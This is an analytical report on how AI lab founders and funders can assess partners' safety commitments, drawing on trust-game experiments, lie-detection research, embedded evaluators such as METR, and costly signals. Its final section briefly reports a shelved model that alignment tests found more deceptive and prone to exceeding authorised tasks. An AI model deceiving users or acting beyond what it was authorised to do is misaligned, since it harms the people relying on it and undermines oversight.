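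Extending trust in stages also requires that the founder be able to stop. Anthropic will be able to leave its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but a founder who sells a whole lab hands over everything at once and usually has nothing left to withhold. The remaining check is any takeover undertakings that an outside supervisor monitors.

### What caution costs

Small steps protect the person extending trust, but they can leave the two sides jointly worse off. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had pairs of people play a repeated game in which a sender could extend low, medium or high trust, and a receiver could return it or default. Other pairs played a version with only high trust or none. In the baseline game, a sender who withheld trust got 24 points. High trust gave the sender 56 points if the receiver returned it and 0 if the receiver defaulted,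 while low trust gave 32 and 20 respectively.

The smaller steps raised the two players' combined earnings in only one of the four pairs of treatments. In that pair, three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted, and the sender's reward for successful trust was low. In the other three pairs, most senders were willing to extend high trust at once when they had no smaller option, so the small steps either didn't help or held back profitable cooperation. The researchers calculated that in the baseline game, high trust from the start beats no trust if more than about 16% of receivers are trustworthy.

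The running example's 30% would pass that test. But a sender in the experiment lost only 24 points when a partner defaulted, while a founder may be risking the lab's whole purpose. Staging is most useful when few partners are trustworthy or when misplaced trust does a lot of damage. The potential damage gives founders who fear catastrophe a reason to extend trust in stages, even if they are optimistic about people.

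Starting small reveals a partner's competence better than its honesty. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied buyers who place trial orders with firms in developing countries to find out whether they can handle a large project. A dishonest firm can wait for the large order before it cheats, but an incompetent one will do badly on the trial. A compute supplier that delivers a thousand chips on time has shown that it can deliver, but not what it would do if a richer customer wanted the same chips.

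Founders may sometimes want stakes to rise quickly. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, modelled an adviser who reports to a decision-maker whose aims may differ from the adviser's. When the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement for both starts with smaller stakes and raises them faster. At one level of bias, the stakes quadruple at every stage. The prospect of much larger decisions gives a biased decision-maker a reason to act fairly in early ones. The adviser doesn't want to expose the bias immediately, because that would end honest communication.

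A lab that has to share worrying test results with an investor faces a similar tradeoff. If it raises the stakes quickly, the investor may treat it fairly for a while, but the lab would learn less about the investor than if it raised them slowly.

### What a founder can check between stages

A record is useful only if the founder can see whether the partner kept its promises. Lenders face the same problem with new borrowers. According to *Monitoring and Reputation*, an economic model of lending, borrowers typically build their early reputations by repaying a bank that monitors them.

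In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues argued that AI developers needed to go beyond publishing principles and make claims that outsiders could check against evidence. Their ten proposals included third-party audits, shared incident reports, records of how a system was built and run, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. The table applies this idea to promises about safety.

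| What to check | Evidence to request | How an uncommitted lab could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety work | Usage logs for each project, compared with the promised share | Count research that mainly improves products |
| Release decisions | Dates of test results and launches, and the name of whoever could have stopped each launch | Delay only models that weren't ready to sell |
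| Incident reports | When the lab discovered each incident and when it told anyone | Look for fewer problems |
| Access for outsiders | The contract that sets what evaluators can see and publish | Keep them away from the most capable systems |

A compute supplier can measure how much power a lab uses but usually can't tell what the lab uses it for, so it needs the lab's own logs as well. Release decisions are probably the most informative of the four, because a lab can lose a lot of money by delaying a release. The founder or funder should look for a case in which the model was ready to sell, a competitor was close behind, and the lab waited anyway.

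The number of incident reports can mislead, since a lab that reports many incidents may be looking harder. Comparing the incidents a lab reported itself with those outsiders found first is more useful. If outsiders keep finding a lab's incidents first, the lab is either failing to monitor its systems or choosing not to report what it finds.

These checks also work on an investor, acquirer or supplier that develops its own AI, as Google and SpaceX do. If the investor is purely financial, the founder could instead ask how it responded when another company in its portfolio wanted to delay a product.

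### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders used to see mainly what an AI lab chose to send them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private material METR used, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside companies.

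In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

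METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a lab can still withhold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

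An investor can learn from such a report whether informed outsiders agree with the lab about its risks. The investor can't check much of the outsiders' reasoning, so it has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. The redactions withhold details from suppliers that also compete with Anthropic, such as Google.

Before the October terms came out, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the labs to act as a check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. It accepts no payment for its assessments, although labs give it access to their models and free use of them.

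The social ties are a good reason for a funder to want a second evaluator with a different background. Anthropic's power to remove METR's staff does less damage to METR's value as a source of information. METR can't stop a launch, but if Anthropic removed its staff shortly before one, that would itself be an important warning to funders. The warning would help only if they could still withhold money.

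OpenAI made a similar change in November. It had supported outside testing of early model versions since GPT-4. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which would work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If the evaluators' scopes overlap, an investor can check whether different teams reach the same conclusion. Delays matter most to an investor about to commit money, who should ask whether any finished assessment is waiting for publication.

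EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are particularly important for staged trust because if an evaluator asks different questions each year, an investor can't tell whether different results come from changes in the lab or just in the questions.

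The White House accord extends outside checks to companies that labs depend on, such as Google and Nvidia. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. Companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due, and the first contracts may differ considerably. A founder negotiating with Google or Nvidia in January could ask to see the auditor's scope, and ask who can dismiss the auditor and whether anyone outside the company will receive the findings.

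### What silence should count for

A partner's refusal to answer any of these questions should count against it, for reasons Grossman (1981) explained in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom (1981) explained in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose labs have safety scores from 1 to 5, all equally common. A lab can show a funder its score or stay silent, but it can't fake one. If the funder assumes silent labs have an average score of 3, labs with a 4 or 5 will reveal their scores. The labs that are still silent then average 2, so those with a 3 gain by revealing theirs. The remaining labs average 1.5, so those with a 2 reveal their scores as well. Only labs with a 1 gain nothing by revealing their scores, so the funder should treat any silent lab as a 1.

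Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this reasoning in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed higher, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. Senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. Receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing, and senders largely anticipated this. Repeated feedback on their guesses made receivers more sceptical, but a founder chooses a major partner only a few times and may wait years to learn whether the choice was right.

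Silence is weaker evidence when an honest partner would also have a reason for it. The argument for treating silence as a bad sign assumes that the partner is known to have the information and could disclose it without harm to itself. Suppose a partner has a 30% chance of being committed, and that 10% of committed partners and 40% of uncommitted ones would refuse to say how often they had overruled their safety staff. A refusal would lower the chance of commitment to about 10%. If the question were about model architecture, perhaps 50% of committed partners and 60% of uncommitted ones would refuse, and a refusal would lower the chance only to about 26%.

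A partner's silence is more informative when an outside evaluator can review the confidential material, because the partner then has fewer honest reasons to stay silent. A lab that can't show an investor its architecture may still let METR examine it and report a conclusion. METR's right to disclose that a lab has redacted something also matters, because readers can't infer anything from an omission they don't know about. If a partner refuses to share information, a founder can propose a similar review by an evaluator both sides accept, with a report limited to whether the partner kept its promise. If the partner refuses that too, confidentiality is no longer a good explanation.

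## How accurate conversational judgments are

Psychologists and economists have studied three tasks similar to a founder judging an investor over dinner: telling lies from truth, predicting whether a stranger will cooperate, and predicting from an interview how well someone will perform. People tend to do only a little better than chance at the first two, and an ordinary interview can make predictions of performance less accurate. Skilled questioners do considerably better, especially when they have facts to check the answers against.

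### Telling lies from truth

In most experiments on lying, judges decide whether people they have never met are lying or telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each heard 16 statements lasting just under a minute. Half of the statements were lies in nearly every sample, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right about 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

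Suppose that every would-be partner in the running example claims it would give up money for safety. Out of every 100, 30 are committed and the other 70 are lying. A founder who judges as well as the average person in these experiments believes about 18 of the 30 and 37 of the 70. Of the 55 partners the founder believes, only 33% are committed, compared with 30% of all partners. Of those the founder disbelieves, 26% are committed.

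Even this may flatter the founder, because an uncommitted executive who honestly expects to put safety first has no lie to detect.

Some experiments have found much higher accuracy. Average accuracy ranged from 31% in the worst sample to 73% in the best. But results varied most in samples with few judgments, and Bond and DePaulo concluded that the occasional high score was most likely due to luck.

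Meeting face to face doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. Judges who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who heard only sound and 54% for those who had both. Across the experiments, people believed about 65% of what they heard when they talked to the speaker and 56% when they watched the speaker talk to someone else. Talking to the speaker didn't make them better at telling lies from truth. A colleague who listens to a recording of a founder's dinner with an investor may therefore judge the investor as well as the founder does, and be less inclined to believe what the investor says.

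### What skilled questioning adds

Most of the judges in these experiments could not ask questions, and a good interviewer might expect to do better. The best evidence for this comes from Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who argues that interviewers have to draw useful answers out of people. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014), by Levine, Clare and colleagues, an expert interviewed 33 students who had had a chance to cheat and judged every one correctly.

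According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the expert asked how somebody might have cheated and what the student's partner would say in the next interview. The expert also threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, but suggested that cheating for money would be less serious. All four cheaters confessed, and nobody confessed falsely.

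The perfect score is partly due to the low rate of cheating, since calling all 33 students honest would have been right 88% of the time. Catching all four cheaters without a false accusation is still impressive. Much of the skill seems to have been in the questions, because 136 other students who watched the tapes averaged 79%. But the cheaters had already done something they could confess to, whereas an investor who would abandon safety in three years has nothing to confess yet. A founder also can't threaten an investigation.

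Questions can also make judgments less accurate. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare) reported six studies in which small changes in questioning moved accuracy well above or below chance. Both students and experienced judges were over 70% accurate when the questions were good, but bad questions misled even federal investigators. Levine (2023) repeated the test with 81 South Korean students, who judged English-language interviews with Americans. Their accuracy was about 30% with bad questions and up to 65% with good ones.

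A founder who trusts judgments that are only 30% accurate is worse off than one who ignores them. If 30% of partners are committed, and the founder is right about only 30% of committed partners and 30% of uncommitted ones, a partner the founder believes has about a 16% chance of being committed. The founder would do better to reverse every judgment, but couldn't tell that from the conversation.

According to the review *Active Deception Detection*, just talking to people or asking them questions detects deception about as well as watching them. It recommends gathering facts to check what they say and asking questions designed to produce revealing answers. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) put the accuracy of expert questioning at up to 77%, or 85% when questioners held back evidence to see whether the answers contradicted it. For example, a founder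 who learns from a former employee that an investor once pressed a company to skip a test could ask the investor how it handled past delays, without mentioning the test.

### How people discover lies in ordinary life

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie as they hear it. For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had found out. Most had relied on what a third person told them, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with something they already knew. Bond and DePaulo noted that these discoveries often took days, weeks or months.

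The students could report only the lies they had discovered, so their answers don't show how many they never caught. But the answers suggest that a founder should spend more time talking to other people about the partner, which isn't most people's instinct. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, report that people think a liar's behaviour gives the lie away, although they have usually caught lies by other means.

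### Executives on earnings calls

Students telling small lies may not resemble a chief executive with a company to protect. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) analysed 29,663 transcripts of calls from 2003 to 2007 in which executives of US companies discussed quarterly results with investors. They labelled an executive's remarks deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to that quarter's accounts, and built a statistical model to identify those remarks from the words used.

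About 14% of executives' remarks were deceptive under the loosest definition of a serious correction, and fewer than 2% were under the strictest, which required the securities regulator to allege fraud or a material misstatement. The model did best on finance chiefs under the strictest definition. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of their remarks, it caught 27% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. Fewer than 5% of the flagged remarks were deceptive, because deception was so rare.

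If the model worked equally well on partners' claims about safety, a flag would lower the chance that the partner in the running example is committed from 30% to 13%, while no flag would raise it only to 35%. As with an easy test, the founder would learn more from a bad result than from a good one.

Chief executives and chief financial officers in the deceptive group appealed more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows". Chief executives also used more extremely positive words and fewer words expressing anxiety. A founder could listen for these habits, but executives can read the research and change how they talk. It's also unclear whether live questioning helps, because the model did about as well on prepared remarks as on answers to questions.

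The labels are imperfect because Larcker and Zakolyukina had to assume that the executives knew the accounts were wrong, and because some misstatements may never have been discovered.

### Predicting whether a stranger will cooperate

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma come closer to a founder's problem because the judge has to predict what someone will choose. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who plans to defect therefore has a reason to seem cooperative beforehand.

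Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, had 99 students, who knew they would then play this game, talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each student predicted what the other two would do, for a total of 198 predictions. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, although only 26% of choices were defections.

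The conversation clearly helped. The figures imply that students trusted about 89% of the people who went on to cooperate and 60% of those who went on to defect, which gives trust a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A founder who judged people equally well could raise the running example's 30% to 39% after coming to trust a partner, or lower it to about 10% after coming to distrust one. The students' distrust was more informative than their trust, partly because it was so rare.

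Later experiments found a smaller effect. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three new studies and combines their results with those from Frank, Gilovich and Regan and two other studies. Overall, the odds that a player would predict cooperation were 2.2 times as high for someone who went on to cooperate as for someone who went on to defect. If players trusted 80% of cooperators, they would also trust about 65% of defectors. At that accuracy, a founder's trust in a partner would raise the estimated chance of commitment from 30% to about 35%.

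One of the three new studies found no ability to predict, while another found odds four times as high for cooperators. The study that found no ability had the largest groups, and each person had less chance to talk. A founder might take this as a reason to meet an investor alone instead of with six colleagues, though the evidence is thin.

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes and then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. About 66% of choices were cooperative, but the students couldn't predict who would defect. People who watched a video without knowing about the game came closest to beating chance, but they reliably beat it only when judging the opposite sex. Because this result appeared in just one subgroup, it could easily be luck.

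A disguised test, such as Hassabis's dinner with Zuckerberg, can reveal commitment only if someone asks a question that committed and uncommitted people would answer differently. Manson's students had no reason to ask such questions, so their failure doesn't show that a well-designed disguised test would fail.

People are still hard to read when more money is at stake. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, asked people to estimate the chance that contestants on a television game show would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The estimates averaged seven percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. The observers correctly expected more cooperation from contestants who volunteered a promise, and could to some extent tell truth from lies when the host asked about a contestant's intentions. A founder may therefore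 find it useful to notice whether a partner offers a commitment before being asked for one.

### What interviews do to a prediction

Employers have the same problem as founders and far more data. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. They argued that earlier reviews overstated how well the methods work by overcorrecting for the fact that employers can observe job performance only in the people they hire. After revision, the correlation with performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale.

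If ratings and performance follow bell curves, the 0.19 correlation for unstructured interviews means that a candidate whom interviewers rate above average has roughly a 56% chance of being an above-average performer. With the 0.42 correlation for structured interviews, the chance is about 64%. Structured interviews were the best single predictor on the researchers' list, ahead of tests of job knowledge and general mental ability. Judging sincerity is different from predicting job performance, but most founders' dinners are unstructured interviews, and the comparison suggests that they miss much of what a conversation could reveal.

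Interviewing someone can even make predictions about them less accurate. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades for a semester, using their earlier grades, which are a good guide to later ones. The predictors also interviewed some of the students, and their predictions for those students were less accurate. The researchers think vivid but irrelevant details from the conversation drew attention away from the grades.

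Some interviewees secretly answered at random, choosing between the possible answers using the first letters of the last two words in each question. None of the interviewers reported noticing, and the interviewers felt they had got to know these people about as well as the ones who answered honestly. In a further study, students said they would rather have a random interview than none.

People can evidently form a convincing picture of someone from answers that contain no information, so feeling that they understand the person is poor evidence that they do. This applies to everyone, including Musk with his "evil detector". If a founder already has a partner's voting record or past contracts, a pleasant dinner may lead the founder to give that better evidence less weight.

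### How accurate a probe would need to be

The table shows what different levels of accuracy would mean in the running example, where 30% of would-be partners are committed. It assumes the founder is equally accurate about committed and uncommitted partners.

| Accuracy | Similar result in experiments | Chance of commitment after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | Average judge of lies | 33% | 27% |
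| 65% | Levine's South Korean students, with good questions | 44% | 19% |
| 77% | Expert questioning at its best | 59% | 11% |
| 85% | Expert questioning with withheld evidence | 71% | 7% |
| 95% | None that holds up across studies | 89% | 2% |

A founder's judgments must be correct about 70% of the time for a partner who passes to have an even chance of being committed. Experts have reached that accuracy in interviews about cheating, where there was a fact to uncover. Based on the experiments, a founder without such facts should probably expect a result near the top of the table.

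Having more people judge a partner could help if they made independent mistakes, but their mistakes wouldn't be independent because they would all be hearing the same well-rehearsed account. Even with independent mistakes, 22 people with the ability of Bond and DePaulo's average judge would all have to believe the partner before the chance that the partner was committed reached 90%.

### Whether founders and billionaires are different

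Knowing a partner for years may not help someone read them much better than a stranger could. When researchers let judges see a speaker beforehand, accuracy rose from about 52% to 56%. Bond and DePaulo found that even long-term acquaintances scored within a few points of 50%, and that people were more inclined to believe speakers they knew. In Sparks and colleagues' first study, players who already knew each other did no better than chance. In an earlier experiment, acquainted pairs predicted each other perfectly, but there were too few of them to prove much. Long acquaintance is probably most useful because an old colleague has seen the person make decisions and can rely on those instead of on tone of voice.

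People who badly want to be believed look less honest whether or not they are lying. Judges believed 53% of statements from people with a special incentive and 57% from people without one. A committed investor who is desperate for the deal may therefore make a worse impression than a relaxed one who doesn't care about safety. The evidence is less consistent on whether higher stakes make liars easier to catch, for example by making them nervous. In experiments that varied people's motivation, lies by motivated people were slightly easier to tell from their true statements, but the difference disappeared in comparisons across all the studies.

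Professional experience doesn't help much by itself. Bond and DePaulo's experts included police officers, judges, auditors and job interviewers, and in 20 direct comparisons they were no more accurate than other people. Founders do have knowledge that those experts lacked. Someone who has trained AI models can tell whether an executive's account of a delayed release makes technical sense, and Levine's work suggests that questions are useful because of this kind of context. But this knowledge mainly exposes people who are bluffing about what they know, and someone can understand AI very well without being committed.

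Other differences probably make founders' judgments less accurate than students'. Researchers usually tell participants when to lie, including those who hate lying. An executive who misleads a founder has chosen to, has had time to prepare, and may have reached the top partly by being persuasive. Prepared lies were slightly harder to detect in the experiments. But a founder gets hours of conversation instead of a minute, and can check the answers afterwards. The experiments can't show how these differences balance out, but none of them gives a founder good reason to expect 80% or 90% accuracy from conversation alone.

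### No error rate exists for AI deals

Nobody knows how often informal probes mislead people who make AI deals. To work this out, researchers would need a list of partners whom founders judged this way, with records of each verdict and of how the partner later behaved. Only a handful of stories exist, and people tell them because they are dramatic or make the judge look wise. Founders who misjudged someone over dinner have little reason to publicise it, and rejected partners usually never get the chance to prove the judge wrong.

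Personal experience can't show most founders or funders whether they judge sincerity better than chance, since someone who has been right three times out of three may just have been lucky. A funder as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's average judge would believe 61% of sincere partners and 53% of insincere ones. To have an 80% chance of showing by the usual statistical standard that this was better than guessing, the funder would need to judge about 600 partners of each kind. A much more accurate judge could show it with a few dozen, but most founders choose fewer major partners than that in a lifetime.

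### Making a probe more informative

The hiring research suggests asking every potential partner the same questions, in the same order, about things they have already done, such as how they responded to a product delay. Free conversation can come afterwards. Without fixed questions, a founder tends to ask likeable people easier questions, and then can't compare their answers with other people's.

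As with a disguised test, the founder should write down beforehand what would count as a good answer. If two people attend the meeting, each should score the answers before they talk to each other, so that one person's enthusiasm doesn't influence both scores. It also helps to estimate before the meeting, from documents alone, how likely the partner is to be committed. The founder then has to say what in the conversation justified changing the estimate, which gives some protection against the mistake Dana's students made.

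Founders and funders can use court filings, former employees and old press releases to learn about a partner's earlier safety problem, then ask about it without revealing what they know. If the partner leaves out the worst part, they can identify that failure without relying on intuition.

The best people to ask are often those the partner once disappointed. They might be founders an investor voted to remove or refused to fund again, founders who left soon after selling to an acquirer, or safety researchers who resigned from a lab. Almost any partner can supply three friendly references, so their praise is weak evidence. Suppose, though, that 80% of committed partners and 40% of uncommitted ones would get a fair report from someone they had let down. One such report would raise the chance that a partner is committed from 30% to 46%, and two from people with separate experiences of the partner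 could raise it to 63%.

People the partner has disappointed can be bitter or mistaken, so the founder should ask them what the partner promised, what it did, and whether any emails or contracts show it. Some will have signed agreements not to criticise the partner. The founder can ask the partner to waive those agreements for a single confidential conversation, and should be wary if it refuses.

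## Whether costly actions separate committed partners from others

People whom a partner has disappointed can tell a founder what the partner did, but often not why. Researchers have studied what investors give up for good causes, and several AI companies have recently taken expensive steps that they said were for safety. In each case, a founder can ask whether a partner that didn't care about the cause would have done the same.

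### Returns that impact investors give up

Impact funds promise investors some social or environmental good as well as a profit. In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) compared 159 of them with 4,500 ordinary venture capital funds launched between 1995 and 2014. The impact funds returned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary funds of the same age, industry and region.

A low return is a sacrifice only if the investor expected it. Barber and colleagues estimated the return investors could have expected from each fund, mainly from the performance of the manager's earlier funds, then examined which funds about 3,500 investors chose. The choices imply that investors would accept an expected return 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower from an impact fund than from an ordinary one. On the higher estimate, the average investor liked an impact fund at the 41st percentile of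 expected performance as much as an ordinary fund at the 59th.

A gap of that size adds up to a lot of money over ten years, the usual life of such a fund. In that time, $100 million grows to $259 million at 10% a year, but to $197 million at 7%.

Development organisations and foundations, which have a social mission, accepted 3.4 to 6.2 points less, but investors under political or regulatory pressure also accepted 2.3 to 3.3 points less. American banks, for example, can use impact funds to help satisfy the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages them to serve poorer neighbourhoods.

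A founder who knows only that an investor accepted lower returns can't tell whether it did so for its mission or because a regulator demanded it. This matters because a bank that invests to satisfy a regulator has little reason to continue once the rule changes. The founder could check whether the investor made similar investments before the regulatory pressure began, or in countries without such rules.

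### A pledge that attracts customers

The Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006 with support from the United Nations, commit investors to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Signatories pay an annual fee and publish a yearly report. By the end of 2021 nearly 4,000 institutions had signed, and together they managed more than $120 trillion.

*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 684 signatories owned different shares from investors who hadn't signed. It scored each investor's portfolio for every year from 2003 to 2017, using the average of three agencies' ESG ratings of the companies in it.

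Outside the United States, signatories scored slightly higher than non-signatories, by about 13% of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical signatory scored higher than about 55% of non-signatories. These signatories' scores also rose after they signed.

American signatories scored no better than other American investors, even when they claimed to apply ESG criteria to all their shares. Those that reported not using the criteria scored 0.26 standard deviations worse than investors who had never signed.

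The most likely reason is commercial. American investors were more likely to sign after poor returns, and they attracted more client money after signing. Gibson Brandon and colleagues found no similar inflow elsewhere. When a pledge is easy to make and brings in clients, investors who don't care about its content have good reason to sign.

Some American signatories may have been sincere but worried that acting on the pledge would breach their legal duty to clients. In Britain, signatories' scores improved relative to other investors' after a government-backed legal body confirmed in 2013 that considering ESG factors did not conflict with that duty. Gibson Brandon and colleagues also checked whether American signatories were buying badly rated companies to reform them, and found no sign that those companies later improved.

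Barber and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the same pledge. In their data, signatories accepted lower expected returns from impact funds, especially after signing. They studied money locked up for ten years, whereas Gibson Brandon and colleagues studied shares that an investor can sell in a day. A founder should therefore ask what an investor who signed a pledge bought, sold or turned down afterwards, preferably in deals like the one under discussion.

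### What founders pay for a reputable investor

Founders also give up money to get the partner they want. Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, surveyed young technology companies that had applied to a programme at MIT. Fifty-one of them had received more than one offer in their first professional funding round, for a total of 148 offers. Hsu compared offers made to the same company, so differences between companies couldn't explain the results.

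Investors who had done more deals in the company's industry than most other investors had nearly three times the odds of having their offer accepted. They also paid 10% to 14% less per share, which would take $2 million to $2.8 million off a $20 million valuation. Only 43% of the companies took the offer with the highest valuation. For the rest, the highest valuation was on average a third more than the one they accepted.

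So founders will accept a discount to get more than money from an investor. Here they got experience and contacts, which help a company grow whether or not the investor cares about safety. The founder also bears the cost of the discount, so it isn't evidence of the investor's priorities.

A reputation could still restrain an investor who wants to keep it. Hsu, citing earlier research on firms that vouch for others, says the reputation must be worth more than the most its owner could gain from a single dishonest endorsement. In the late 1990s, when most of the companies Hsu studied raised their money, a venture capital firm's reputation was probably worth more than any one small deal. It is much less certain that this condition holds for an investor whose stake in a single AI lab is worth tens of billions of dollars.

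### Scores on the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about testing their AI systems, securing them and informing the public. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how the companies followed up. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

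OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%. Apple, which signed at least ten months after the others, scored lowest at 13%.

Some of the points were easy to earn. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. Most got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they didn't generate either.

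The companies did worst where a promise required spending or outside scrutiny. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

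A high total doesn't show that a company kept its promises, because Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed and gave credit even when a company's other conduct was inconsistent with the disclosure. A company with a large policy staff can publish more, and one with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six may be more committed, but they are also among the richest and most closely watched companies on the list.

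OpenAI ranked first for a period in which one of its safety leaders resigned in protest. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who jointly led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and said management had no intention of giving the team the resources it had promised. A funder who relied only on the published record would have missed this.

### Claude, ChatGPT and a dispute on OpenAI's board

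In October 2023, CSET used the first releases of Claude and ChatGPT as a case study in costly signals. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic already had Claude but waited until another company had released something similarly capable. CSET treated the business Anthropic lost by waiting as an installment cost, and as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed ChatGPT. Amodei has since given much the same account, saying in a podcast interview covered in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision.

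What Anthropic gave up by waiting to release its chatbot is obvious now, but it wasn't in mid-2022. Hardly anyone expected a chatbot to attract 100 million users in two months, and giving up a benefit it didn't foresee doesn't show what a lab would knowingly sacrifice. Anthropic was also a small company that might have struggled to serve so many people, and an uncommitted lab in its position could have waited just to improve the product.

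The months after ChatGPT's launch are better evidence. The size of the market was clear by December 2022, but Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. Some of that delay may have been ordinary preparation, though, and the restraint didn't last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Anthropic later released models it described as the most advanced available, after giving early staff and investors the impression that it wouldn't.

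Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded Toner in an email for putting the company at risk during an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The disagreement added to a wider loss of trust, and that November the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

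Toner's praise for Anthropic deserves some extra weight, because directors seldom gain by complimenting a competitor. Altman's anger shows less about OpenAI, since most chief executives would object to a director criticising the company while regulators were investigating it. A funder could learn more by asking whether Toner had raised the same concerns internally first, and what OpenAI had done about them.

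### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

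Holding back a finished model is expensive when competitors release theirs every few weeks, but a company interested only in profit might have shelved this model too. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a faulty product, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts doesn't want it to do either.

OpenAI also had a political reason for caution. The news came in the same week as the White House accord, when the leading labs were trying to persuade the government that voluntary commitments would be enough. A lab that had just stopped one of its own launches could make that argument more easily.

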